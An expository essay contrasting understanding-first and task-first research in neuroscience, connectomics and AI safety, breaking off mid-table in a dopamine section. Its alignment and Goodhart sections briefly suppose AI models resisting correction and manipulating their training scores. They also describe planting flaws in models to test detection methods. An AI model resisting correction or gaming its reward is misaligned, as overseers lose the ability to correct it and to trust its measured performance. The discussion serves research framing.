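# Understanding-first and task-first research in neuroscience, genomics and AI safety

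## Two ways to set a field's goals

Scientists who study a complicated system, such as a brain or a genome, have to decide what to aim for first. They can try to explain how the system works and expect practical uses to come later. Or they can pick a problem, agree on how to measure success, and use whatever method scores best. Researchers in neuroscience and genomics have decades of experience with both strategies. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, now face the same choice. In 2025 and 2026, teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic that study the inner workings of AI models turned from full explanation towards more immediate safety tasks.

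The immediate goal of understanding-first research is to explain how a system works, with uses expected later. A meteorologist studying why only some thunderclouds produce hail is doing understanding-first research. The immediate goal of task-first research is a measured result on a stated problem, by any method that works. For example, a team might try to cut the error in tomorrow's rainfall forecast, regardless of whether the gain comes from physics or from patterns in old records. The immediate goal of tool-first research is an instrument, dataset or method that others will use, such as a better weather radar.

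These labels apply to projects, so one laboratory may run all three kinds in a year. The meteorologist, the forecasters and the radar engineers may also hope for the same eventual result, such as fewer ruined harvests, but they differ in what they would count as success at the end of the current project.

### Explaining, predicting and controlling

People use the word "understanding" for several abilities, and someone can have one without the others. *Theories of Explanation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, roughly defines explaining an event as identifying its cause. Predicting means stating an outcome before observing it, and controlling a system means acting on it to change what it does. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017) gives an example of prediction without explanation: a person who knows no physics can say for certain that a tossed coin will come down, but may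 have no idea why. A barometer lets people predict a storm but not control it, since pushing the needle doesn't affect the weather. A randomised drug trial can give control without explanation, because doctors may learn that a drug cures patients while nobody knows how it works.

The drug trial comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), which uses it to show what a mechanistic explanation adds. This kind of explanation describes a system's parts, their interactions, and how these produce its behaviour. For the nerve impulse, the brief electrical pulse nerve cells use to signal, it covers the cell's membrane, the membrane's channels, the charged atoms on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. Philosophers disagree about how much detail is enough. The Hodgkin-Huxley model of the impulse gave a role to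 the opening and closing of channels but did not specify the molecular machinery that opens them. The philosopher Carl Craver therefore calls it a mere "mechanism sketch". Critics of that view reply that omitting detail can improve an explanation.

One might expect the truer model to give the better forecast as well. Sometimes it does not, and the statistician Galit Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows why with the standard breakdown of a forecast's expected squared error:

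expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form. Variance comes from estimating the model on a limited sample, because the estimates differ from one sample to another. A researcher who wants to explain tries to minimise bias, while one who wants to predict minimises the sum of squared bias and variance, and may accept a false model to do so. Suppose the noise is 10. A correct model with many quantities to estimate has no bias and a variance of 5, for a total error of 15. A cruder model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has a total error of 13, so it predicts better even though its form is wrong.

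Shmueli considers prediction as important as explanation. A good predictive model indicates how predictable something is, so if a theory predicts it much less accurately, there is a lot left to discover. But when Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information-systems journals, they found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, only seven of which included proper predictive modelling or testing.

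### Why this is not basic against applied science

The choice can sound like the old division between basic and applied science. That division owes much of its influence to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) told the president that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends", but that it is "the pacemaker of technological progress". He argued that basic research produces general knowledge, which applied research uses to answer particular practical questions. Since nobody can tell in advance which inquiries will prove useful, but some surely will, he thought a country should fund many and leave the scientists free. Bush did not expect industry to fund enough basic research. Between 1930 and 1940, spending on industrial research rose from $116 million to $240 million, while research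 spending in colleges and universities rose only from $20 million to $31 million.

A committee under Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, supplied much of the reasoning. It warned of a "perverse law" by which applied research drives out pure research under pressure for immediate results, unless someone deliberately protects pure research. Decades before anyone sequenced a genome, the committee also described a separate category close to tool-first research. It called this background research and included mapping, collecting weather data, measuring physical constants and setting standards for drugs. The aims and methods of such work are fairly clear before it starts, so large teams can plan it.

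"Basic research" was then a new category. Kaldewey and Schauz say it emerged in the 1930s and 1940s and became dominant after 1945. Later writers drew from Bush a "linear model", in which ideas move from basic research through applied research to products. Backhouse and Maas note that historians have examined whether the 1945 report really affirmed this model.

In *Completing the Bush Model*, a talk on the argument of his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the political scientist Donald Stokes argued against the idea that the quest for understanding conflicts with a concern for use. His main example was Louis Pasteur, who wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level in order to deal with diseased silkworms, anthrax in sheep, spoiled wine and rabies. Because Pasteur belongs at both ends of a single line from basic to applied research, Stokes rejected the line and replaced it with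 two separate yes-or-no questions, one about whether research seeks fundamental understanding and the other about whether it is concerned with use.

| | No consideration of use | Consideration of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Quest for fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **No such quest** | Unnamed by Stokes, but "not empty" | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison on electric light) |

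Edison's place in the table shows how a strict focus on a task can lead someone to miss a discovery. One night Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, noted an odd effect and went back to work on the light bulb. Stokes, following the historian Nathan Rosenberg, suggested that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about the effect. Stokes also described cases in which technology gave science something new to study. At General Electric, Irving Langmuir studied surfaces of electronic components that no scientist had seen before the company made them, and his work led to a Nobel Prize and valuable patents. The study of neural networks is similar, since engineers built the networks before anyone could explain them.

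By July 2026 the US government had sided with Stokes. In *Science*, a report to the president from the White House science office, Michael Kratsios (2026) declares that the linear model no longer holds and cites Pasteur's quadrant in support. Like Bush's report, it argues for a funding policy, and it is weak evidence on the empirical question of how much any kind of research returns for its cost.

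Stokes's table sorts research by motive, but the choice between understanding-first and task-first research is about what a project has to produce first and how people will judge it. Two people in Pasteur's quadrant with identical motives can still disagree about that. One may want to find out what the microbe does before attempting a vaccine, while the other may want to try fifty preparations on chickens and keep whichever works. Most disagreement in AI safety is of this kind, since nearly everyone involved has a use in mind.

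### Brains, genomes and neural networks

Brains signal through neurons, cells that send electrical impulses. A synapse is a junction where one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, and experience can change them.

DNA is a long molecule that carries inherited information as a sequence of four kinds of chemical units, written A, C, G and T. An organism's full sequence is its genome. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use to make a working molecule, most often a protein. A variant is a difference in the sequence between people. Many variants have no noticeable effect, but some raise or lower the risk of a disease.

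An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through many layers of units that each do simple arithmetic. Its weights set how strongly one unit influences the next. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers the units produce for a particular input. Weights correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses, and activations to the firing of neurons. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, the people who run a network can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them and run the same input again. But reading them all yields only a very long list of numbers.

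### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr held that understanding a machine that processes information requires answering questions at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which Marr called computational theory, concerns what the machine does and why. The cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because the conditions that shoppers and shops place on a bill together define addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should stay the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles. Returning an item should cancel its price.

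The middle level consists of a representation, which is a way of writing the numbers, and an algorithm, which is a procedure for working on them. To add 37 and 25 in ordinary digits, the register adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and gets 62. A binary register adds 100101 and 11001 to get 111110, which is also 62. The bottom level is the physical implementation, which may be gears in one register, transistors in another, and neurons in a child who does the sum by hand.

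The levels constrain one another only loosely, so someone may know one without knowing the others. An engineer with a full wiring diagram of the register might not realise that it adds, and a shopper who knows that it adds can predict every total without knowing whether it works in binary. But if the register has a fault that appears only when it carries a digit, the shopper will predict those totals wrongly, and a repairer will need to know the algorithm to find the fault. Which level counts as understanding therefore depends partly on what one wants to use the understanding for.

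Marr thought the top level mattered most, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, with one for the algorithm in general and another for its commitment to particular mechanisms. Poggio later recalled that the discussions began in 1976 with the organism's behaviour as the top level, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. A record of behaviour shows what an animal does, but Marr also wanted to know what problem the animal is solving and why its solution is suitable.

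### Alignment and the possible deadline

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Training can leave a model with goals that nobody intended, and a sufficiently capable model might act on those goals and resist correction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, reports that what models can do has grown exponentially, while knowledge of how they do it has grown much more slowly. The survey gives the field the aims of evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour, and finds that researchers have split into several camps over how complete an explanation these aims require.

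Alignment research may have a deadline, which neuroscience and genomics have not had. If developers build a system that people can no longer correct, safety research that matures afterwards will be too late. Nobody knows whether or when this will happen, but the possibility lowers the value of research with a long lag, meaning the time between a piece of understanding and its first practical use. Bush argued that some fraction of basic research is certain to produce useful results. That is a good argument for a country that can wait, but it doesn't show that any of those results will come in the next five years.

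A field facing a deadline may still have reason to put understanding first. If developers don't know why a safety method works on today's models, it may fail on a stronger one, and they may have no warning. Bush's report credits government coordination with bringing penicillin from the laboratory to mass production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have taken. The Bowman committee, which had just watched scientists work under a real deadline, nevertheless called much of science's wartime success "unhealthy" because it had displaced the basic work on which later applications would depend.

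### Benchmarks, proxy tasks and Goodhart's law

Task-first research needs a way to score methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. A proxy task is a measurable task used in place of a goal that nobody can test directly. Alignment researchers cannot test how a future, more capable system will behave, so they may plant a flaw in a present-day model and see whether a method finds it. The score is useful as long as methods that find planted flaws also tend to find natural ones. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) states the general condition that a benchmark is valid only while performance on it correlates with the capability it was designed to detect.

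That correlation tends to weaken once people work to raise the score. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in 1975, when monetary measures broke down after central banks adopted them as targets, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for distinguishing between students the more everyone expects them to get one.

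*Embedded Agency* (2019), following work by Manheim and Garrabrant, describes four ways in which this happens. In the regressional form, the measure is imperfect, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly. In the extremal form, hard selection picks cases outside the range in which the measure worked. The tallest person in the country, for example, may have a medical condition that makes running difficult. In the causal form, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example: informative answers tend to be longer, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then gives longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial form, someone manipulates the measure on purpose, as when a player stuffs his shoes to seem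 taller.

The harm from optimizing a measure depends on how it differs from the true goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it does damage. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, or how often very large discrepancies occur. If these are common enough, a search for the highest scores may mostly find errors in the measure.

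Every field that measures progress with a score runs this risk, but AI adds to it. Training a network already means optimising a measure, and the adversarial form of the risk can also come from the model itself, if it learns to manipulate the score. In neuroscience and genomics, the risk comes from researchers who chase a benchmark, not from the neurons or genes they study. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate the score, but called it entirely plausible that later models would do so.

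## Mapping the wiring of nervous systems

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system, or in part of one, and the synapses between them. Making one is tool-first research, and other laboratories use the finished map to study taste, walking or courtship. Many people who make connectomes also hope that knowing which neurons connect to which will explain much of what a brain does. Neuroscientists have had the complete wiring of one animal, a small worm, for forty years, so there is now some evidence on whether that hope is justified.

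### From a brain to a graph

Researchers can map a brain only after the animal's death. They fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, then cut it into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair. In a thicker slice, each wire would blur into the ones above and below it. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to image the tissue. A team can cut all the slices first, collect them on a flexible tape and photograph them one by one. Or it can photograph the top of a solid block of tissue, shave off that layer and photograph the next. Both methods usually rely on electron microscopes, because ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve the thinnest wires.

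Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron through them. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one of Google's tracing programs, a flood-filling network, which starts from a single pixel and finds all the other pixels that belong to the same object. Other programs look for synapses. Tracing programs sometimes break one neuron into pieces or fuse two neurons into one, and a false fusion assigns to one neuron its neighbour's connections. People therefore check and correct the reconstruction by hand, a step known as proofreading.

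The finished map is a graph in which each neuron is a point and each connection is an arrow labelled with its number of synapses. If neuron A makes 12 synapses onto neuron B, and B makes none onto A, the graph has an arrow from A to B labelled 12 and no arrow back. Researchers often use this count to estimate the connection's strength. But electron microscope images contain very little information about molecules, such as the chemical a neuron releases or the receptors that detect it, so researchers have to infer from other evidence whether A's synapses excite or inhibit B.

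### The maps so far

| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | about 5,000 |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | about 3,000 | about 550,000 |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | about 139,000 | about 50 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre (MICrONS) | 2025 | over 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons | about 500 million |
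| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,691 | about 125 million |

The first worm map took a decade of manual work at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts its cost at about $16,500 per neuron, or roughly $5 million for the animal. By 2021 researchers had mapped eight more worms in two years, which Jain and Lichtman count as a forty-fold speedup. In recent projects on larval zebrafish, the cost has fallen to roughly $100 per neuron, mostly because of faster microscopes and automated tracing.

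The fly maps still needed a lot of human labour. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind FlyWire, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reports that a team led from Harvard and Princeton added the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, in June 2026. The male map, the largest complete brain map by number of neurons, followed in September, after Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a private institute in Virginia, had worked together for about ten years. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour on the male map at 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron.

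The mouse block has more synapses than any of the fly maps, but at a cubic millimetre it is far less than one per cent of a mouse brain. Many of its wires extend beyond the block, and people have proofread only some of its neurons. Its great advantage is that the MICrONS team also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. By comparing these recordings with the wiring, the team found that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect to one another.

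Some discoveries come directly from comparing maps. Researchers who compared a male and a female fly found that most of the neurons that carry signals in from the senses or out to the muscles are much the same in both sexes. The differences cluster in regions associated with decisions and the control of behaviour. Just under five per cent of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ in form between the sexes, but they make so many connections that 12 per cent of the male's neurons are wired differently. Earlier work mostly studied individual cell types and the genes active in them, and could not have produced a figure for the whole brain.

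### What the worm's wiring left out

The founders of the worm project wanted not just to map the animal's nervous system but to connect it to the worm's genes and behaviour. The work led to important discoveries about how cells descend from one another and how some of them are programmed to die, but Jain and Lichtman, among the leading advocates of connectomics, concede that a "grand synthesis" has been "elusive". Although the map did not produce that synthesis, other scientists clearly found it useful. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 case for mapping a whole mouse brain, points out that the worm paper had gathered thousands of citations, and that the yearly number had risen in almost every year since publication.

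In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), Cornelia Bargmann, who studies worms, and Eve Marder, who studies crabs and lobsters, gave reasons why a wiring diagram might not be enough to explain how a nervous system works. A main example was a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. Neuroscientists had known its wiring for decades. But chemicals called neuromodulators change how excitable its neurons are and how strong its synapses are, so the same wiring can produce several rhythms, and a neuron can switch from one rhythm to another. A wiring diagram therefore contains many possible circuits, and the modulators present at a given moment determine which are active. Bargmann and Marder concluded that researchers need to record from the neurons and measure the modulators as well as map the wiring.

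Ten years later, Francesco Randi and colleagues tested the point on the worm itself in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms in which a pulse of light could switch on a single neuron, then watched which other neurons in the head responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and recorded whether each signal excited or inhibited its target, how strong it was and how fast it arrived. They also built a model from the anatomical map and used it to predict the same quantities.

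The measurements differed from the model's predictions. In many cases one neuron set off another, sometimes in less than a second, although no synapse joined them. To find out how, the team repeated the experiment with mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift from one cell to another without a synapse. In these worms, some responses disappeared. The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

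This is strong evidence because it comes from the animal with the best-studied connectome and because the researchers caused the activity themselves instead of looking for correlations. The map is still useful, since nobody could have recognised that those signals travelled outside the wiring without a complete list of the wires.

### Predicting a fly's activity from its wiring

Two studies of the fruit fly had the opposite result. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), built an artificial neural network with the real connections among 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They did not know how quickly each type of neuron responds or how strong each synapse is, so they estimated those values by training the network to detect motion in videos. They used no recordings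 from real neurons in the training, but the trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 published studies of the fly's visual neurons.

This success depended on knowing the circuit's function as well as its wiring. In Marr's terms, the researchers supplied the top level, what the system computes, and used the connectome to narrow down the levels below. That works for motion detection, which biologists had studied for decades, but nobody can specify the function of most of the brain so precisely. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the approach is more likely to work when each neuron connects to only a small share of the others, as is usual in real brains.

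In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled the fly's whole central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, without specifying a task. One of the model's predictions concerns feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and the researchers wanted to know which neurons carry the signal from the taste cells to the muscles.

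They began with the FlyWire graph and gave each connection a strength proportional to its number of synapses. A connection with 30 synapses therefore pushes three times as hard as one with ten. For the direction of the push they used another program's guess at which chemical each neuron releases, since some chemicals excite and others inhibit. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

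rate of change of voltage = (resting voltage − voltage + input) ÷ time constant

Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting level. Excitatory input raises it and inhibitory input lowers it. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sends a signal to every neuron it connects to, and resets.

The researchers then switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the model. The activity spread to the motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, and the neurons that fired along the way were candidates for a real fly's feeding circuit. The researchers also switched on the model neurons in the brain's feeding region, one type at a time, to predict which types would make the motor neuron fire in a real fly.

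To check these predictions, they used flies genetically modified so that light made a chosen type of neuron fire, then watched whether the proboscis came out. Neurons that activated the motor neuron in the model generally made real flies extend the proboscis. The model also identified neurons that respond to sugar and that flies need to start feeding, and it did well on a second behaviour, grooming the antennae.

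It is surprising that such a crude model works at all. All its neurons have identical electrical properties and stay silent until stimulated, and it leaves out neuropeptides and the direct electrical junctions between cells. These omissions include the signals that Randi and colleagues found to matter in the worm. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Feeding and grooming are quick responses with fairly direct routes from sensation to movement, and the fly model only had to identify which neurons take part. Randi and colleagues compared signals across most of the worm's head, including between neurons with no direct connection. Wiring may be useful for predicting reflexes but a poor guide to hunger or sleep, which depend more on slow chemical signals.

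Shiu and four co-authors also wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which calls inferring function directly from structure "an unsolved challenge". It adds that passively recording neurons often can't determine the missing quantities either, because many different values fit the same recordings. The report recommends more experiments in which researchers switch neurons on or off and measure the effects.

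Jain and Lichtman respond to the difficulty partly by changing what counts as understanding. They doubt that people will be able to reduce a brain to a simple explanation, since evolution has filled it with accidents and makeshift solutions. They propose to measure understanding by whether a model can simulate a circuit's activity, predict the effects of silencing a neuron or cutting a connection, and generate realistic new wiring diagrams. Performance on each task can be scored, and a large AI model might succeed at all three without anyone being able to follow how it works. The proposal would move connectomics some way from explanation towards prediction. Predicting the effects of silencing a neuron is the hardest of the three tasks for a model that has only learned correlations, because it requires the model to be right about causes.

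### The price of a mouse brain

Mice are mammals, and their brains are much closer to human ones than a fly's is. They also have about 70 million neurons. In 2023 the British research charity Wellcome estimated what it would take to map them all. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that collecting the images would occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years and fill about 500 petabytes, and that the whole project might last up to 17 years. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts Wellcome's costs for each stage:

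| Stage | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning images and tracing neurons | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a whole mouse connectome would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Each neuron would take around three hours, compared with half an hour for the male fly, because mouse neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. Wellcome still recommended a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, provided that someone first finds a way to reduce this labour.

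Andrew Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit company whose method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce a random combination of proteins as a barcode. If two fragments of wire carry the same barcode, they probably belong to the same cell, and the software can join them without a person checking. With 18 proteins, each either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible barcodes. In a whole mouse brain, an average of about 270 neurons would share each barcode, so E11 Bio plans to add more proteins. The company also swells the tissue to several times its size, so that cheaper light microscopes can resolve the wires and show some of the molecules that electron microscopes miss.

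Payne expects these methods to make a mouse connectome at least 100 times cheaper, and predicted in December 2024 that one could be finished in five years. Reducing the cost that much would require eliminating almost all human proofreading. Payne expects imaging to cost a tenth as much and tracing between a tenth and a hundredth, which would bring those two stages down to $38–110 million. But if people still had to do even one per cent of the proofreading, that would add $70–210 million. At the time of the forecast, E11 Bio had shown a pilot study of part of one brain region, the hippocampus. Other groups are working on the same problem. Google has improved its tracing software by adding synthetic neurons to the training data, and the US National Institutes of Health has funded teams at more than 40 institutions to make mapping cheaper and more routine, as UCSF Neurosurgery reported.

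### A "moonshot infrastructure"

The July 2026 White House report by Kratsios, which also rejected the linear model of research, uses the mapping of mammalian brains as its example of work that existing institutions do badly. A doctoral student on a three-year cycle can't do it, ordinary grants are too small and fragmented, and a company could not capture enough of the benefit to justify paying for it. Kratsios suggests a federally supported initiative to build "moonshot infrastructure that scales connectome mapping", with help from companies and philanthropists. The initiative would follow the model of the Human Genome Project, which helped turn DNA sequencing into a cheap commodity. One of the government's new X-Labs, independent teams that work full-time towards set milestones, might start with the circuits for reward and motivation in several small mammals. Kratsios expects the results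 to help with depression, addiction and autism and, more speculatively, with designing safer AI.

The passage gives no budget or timetable for the idea, and connectomics is not one of the six national missions in the budget guidance published with the report. The scale is also uncertain. Kratsios says American science lacks projects that cost tens of millions of dollars and last about five years. That much money might pay for better tools or maps of a few circuits, but at current prices it would cover well under one per cent of a mouse brain.

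Neuroscientists were divided more over who would lose money to pay for connectomics than over connectomics itself. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*, Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah welcomed large projects but feared that, after recent federal cuts, they would squeeze out curiosity-driven research. Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa liked the idea of long-term funding for teams with a mission, but thought neuroscience still needed a great deal of basic research before it could yield treatments. Thomas Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, objected to having to choose between industry and universities, and called the report "kind of out of touch" with what was happening to American science.

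Jeff Lichtman, who helped create modern connectomics, pointed out that the field began in universities and would never have existed if everyone in it had wanted to get rich. The history partly supports both Lichtman and Kratsios. Academic scientists began the work when it had no commercial value, but the male fly map came from a ten-year collaboration among a private institute, a technology company, a government-funded laboratory and universities. A series of short grants probably could not have sustained that collaboration.

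A larger doubt is whether wiring is the right thing to scale up. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that combine structure and activity from the same animal as "exceptionally rare", and expect maps to keep growing faster than recordings of single neurons. Wellcome wanted any whole mouse map to come with many smaller ones from tissue in which researchers had also recorded activity or labelled molecules. Google and its partners have released a preliminary dataset combining structure and activity for a larval zebrafish, which is so transparent that a microscope can record activity across its brain before researchers slice it.

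Bock, who photographed the fly brain mapped in FlyWire, has also turned away from ever larger maps. He has $19 million to build a service for laboratories that lack the equipment, and it will take on smaller projects that compare one piece of tissue with another.

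## Studying behaviour first, and testing methods on a microprocessor

Lappalainen and colleagues could model the fly's motion detectors because biologists already knew what that circuit was for. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), argue that most research on how brains produce behaviour should run in that order, first finding out what an animal is doing and what procedure it follows, and only then looking for the neurons that carry it out. New tools let laboratories switch chosen neurons on and off with light or record from whole populations of them, and the article protested that many papers using these tools included behaviour only as a hasty addition.

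### Why neural data might need an account of behaviour

Krakauer and colleagues start from the difference between finding a cause of a behaviour and understanding the behaviour. Suppose a team switches off a circuit in a mouse and the mouse stops grooming. The team now knows that grooming depends on the circuit, but still couldn't program a robot to groom. Krakauer and colleagues complain that researchers gloss over this gap by writing that the circuit "underlies" or "mediates" the behaviour, which only restates the result.

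Different circuits can also produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can produce several behaviours, as the crab's stomach neurons do. So someone who has only the neural data can't tell which of the many patterns in it matter or what they are for, but a hypothesis about the behaviour narrows down which patterns to investigate.

The barn owl, which locates sounds in the dark, is probably the clearest of the article's four main examples. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could turn that difference into a direction. In his scheme, signals from the two ears travel along fibres that delay them by different amounts, towards neurons that fire only when both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear a tenth of a millisecond early, the neuron that fires is the one whose left-hand fibre delays the signal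 by that much longer than its right-hand fibre. The position of the active neuron therefore gives the direction of the sound. Physiologists later confirmed most of this scheme in owls, because they knew what to look for. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different procedure and circuit.

Research on electric fish shows how an unsuitable task can mislead. These fish generate an electric field and find prey by sensing distortions in it. Prey distort only a small patch of the field, but for years experimenters applied distortions across the whole fish, which the fish interpret as signals from other fish. After other researchers had tracked the fish hunting and calculated what their senses receive, experimenters also tried small distortions and found that the hindbrain processes them differently from distortions across the whole fish.

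Krakauer and colleagues think researchers drew a conclusion about mirror neurons before doing the behavioural work. These neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Some researchers inferred that the neurons let the monkey understand the other's intention. But nobody had run a separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything.

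All this concerns understanding more than usefulness. Another of the four examples is slow movement in Parkinson's disease. Loss of dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release, causes the slowness, and drugs that raise dopamine partly relieve it. Krakauer and colleagues rightly say that neither fact explains why patients move slowly. Behavioural experiments in 2007 suggested that patients have lost an unconscious motivation to move fast, but doctors had already been prescribing the drugs for decades. The four examples are also all successes, and the article doesn't count behavioural theories that proved unproductive.

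### Replies from neuroscientists who study circuits

Some circuit neuroscientists think the field has simply been looking at too few neurons at once. One, quoted in Pocket's *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners*, compared the old methods to watching television one pixel at a time and expected better tools to reveal what groups of neurons do together. Krakauer replied that this swaps "neuron" for "neural circuit" and repeats the mistake.

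György Buzsáki would reverse the order, starting with the brain's own patterns of activity and then asking what they do for the animal. In a podcast debate, Brain Inspired's *György Buzsáki and David Poeppel (Archive BI 84)*, he complained that brain research has always started from the outside world and worked inward. Poeppel, one of Krakauer's co-authors, had defended studying behaviour first in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*.

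The most practical reply, Froemke's *But What Behavior?* (2026), came nine years after the original article. Froemke accepts that the four examples are major successes, but points out that formal theories guided all of them. Most behaviours have no such theory, and Froemke suspects that researchers may be able to build one only after testing animals under highly artificial conditions.

Froemke also doubts that "natural" behaviour, which Krakauer and colleagues want neuroscientists to study, is a useful category for adaptable species such as humans and mice. A 1998 experiment revealed something important about hearing under unnatural conditions. For six weeks, four adults wore moulds that changed the shape of their outer ears. At first they could hardly tell how high up a sound was coming from, but they gradually relearned how. When they took the moulds out, they could locate sounds as well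 as they had before the experiment, so their brains must have kept both the old map from sound to location and the new one.

Behavioural tests can mislead too, because their results can depend on details of the set-up. To find out whether prairie voles form bonds, researchers use a proxy task, measuring whether a vole prefers to huddle with its partner. In 2023 a team bred voles without the receptor for oxytocin, a hormone that many earlier studies had linked to bonding, and these voles seemed to bond normally. But a follow-up found a clear deficit when the animals had lived together for six hours instead of five days.

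Froemke's reply weakens the claim that behavioural theory has to come first, but it doesn't justify the mirror-neuron inference. That inference needed independent evidence about behaviour whether or not the theory came first.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

The prediction-error theory of dopamine, one of the best-known theories in neuroscience, began with behaviour, although Krakauer and colleagues don't use it as an example. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces it to early experiments on learning, including some that Leon Kamin did with rats in the 1960s. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food. If a sound is then always played with the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, even though food always follows. This effect, called blocking, suggests that animals learn when an outcome surprises them, and here the rat already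 expects the food because of the light. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into an equation in 1972. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to events that unfold over time, and engineers used the result, temporal-difference learning, to train machines.

Meanwhile Wolfram Schultz was recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first, most of them fired a burst when the monkey got a drop of juice. After several days in which a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment it was due. Neurons that simply signalled reward would not behave like this. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that Sutton and Barto's rule reproduces the pattern:

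prediction error = reward + γ × next prediction − current prediction

new prediction = current prediction + α × prediction error

A prediction here is an estimate of all the reward still to come. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The learning rate α sets how much each error changes the prediction.

In a simple example, a light is followed by one unit of juice, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so its prediction beforehand stays at 0. When the light appears, the prediction rises to the amount of juice the monkey has learned to expect after it, and the error equals that rise. When the juice arrives, the monkey expects no more, so the error is 1 minus the amount it had predicted.

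| Trial | Light's prediction | Error at the light | Error at the juice | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
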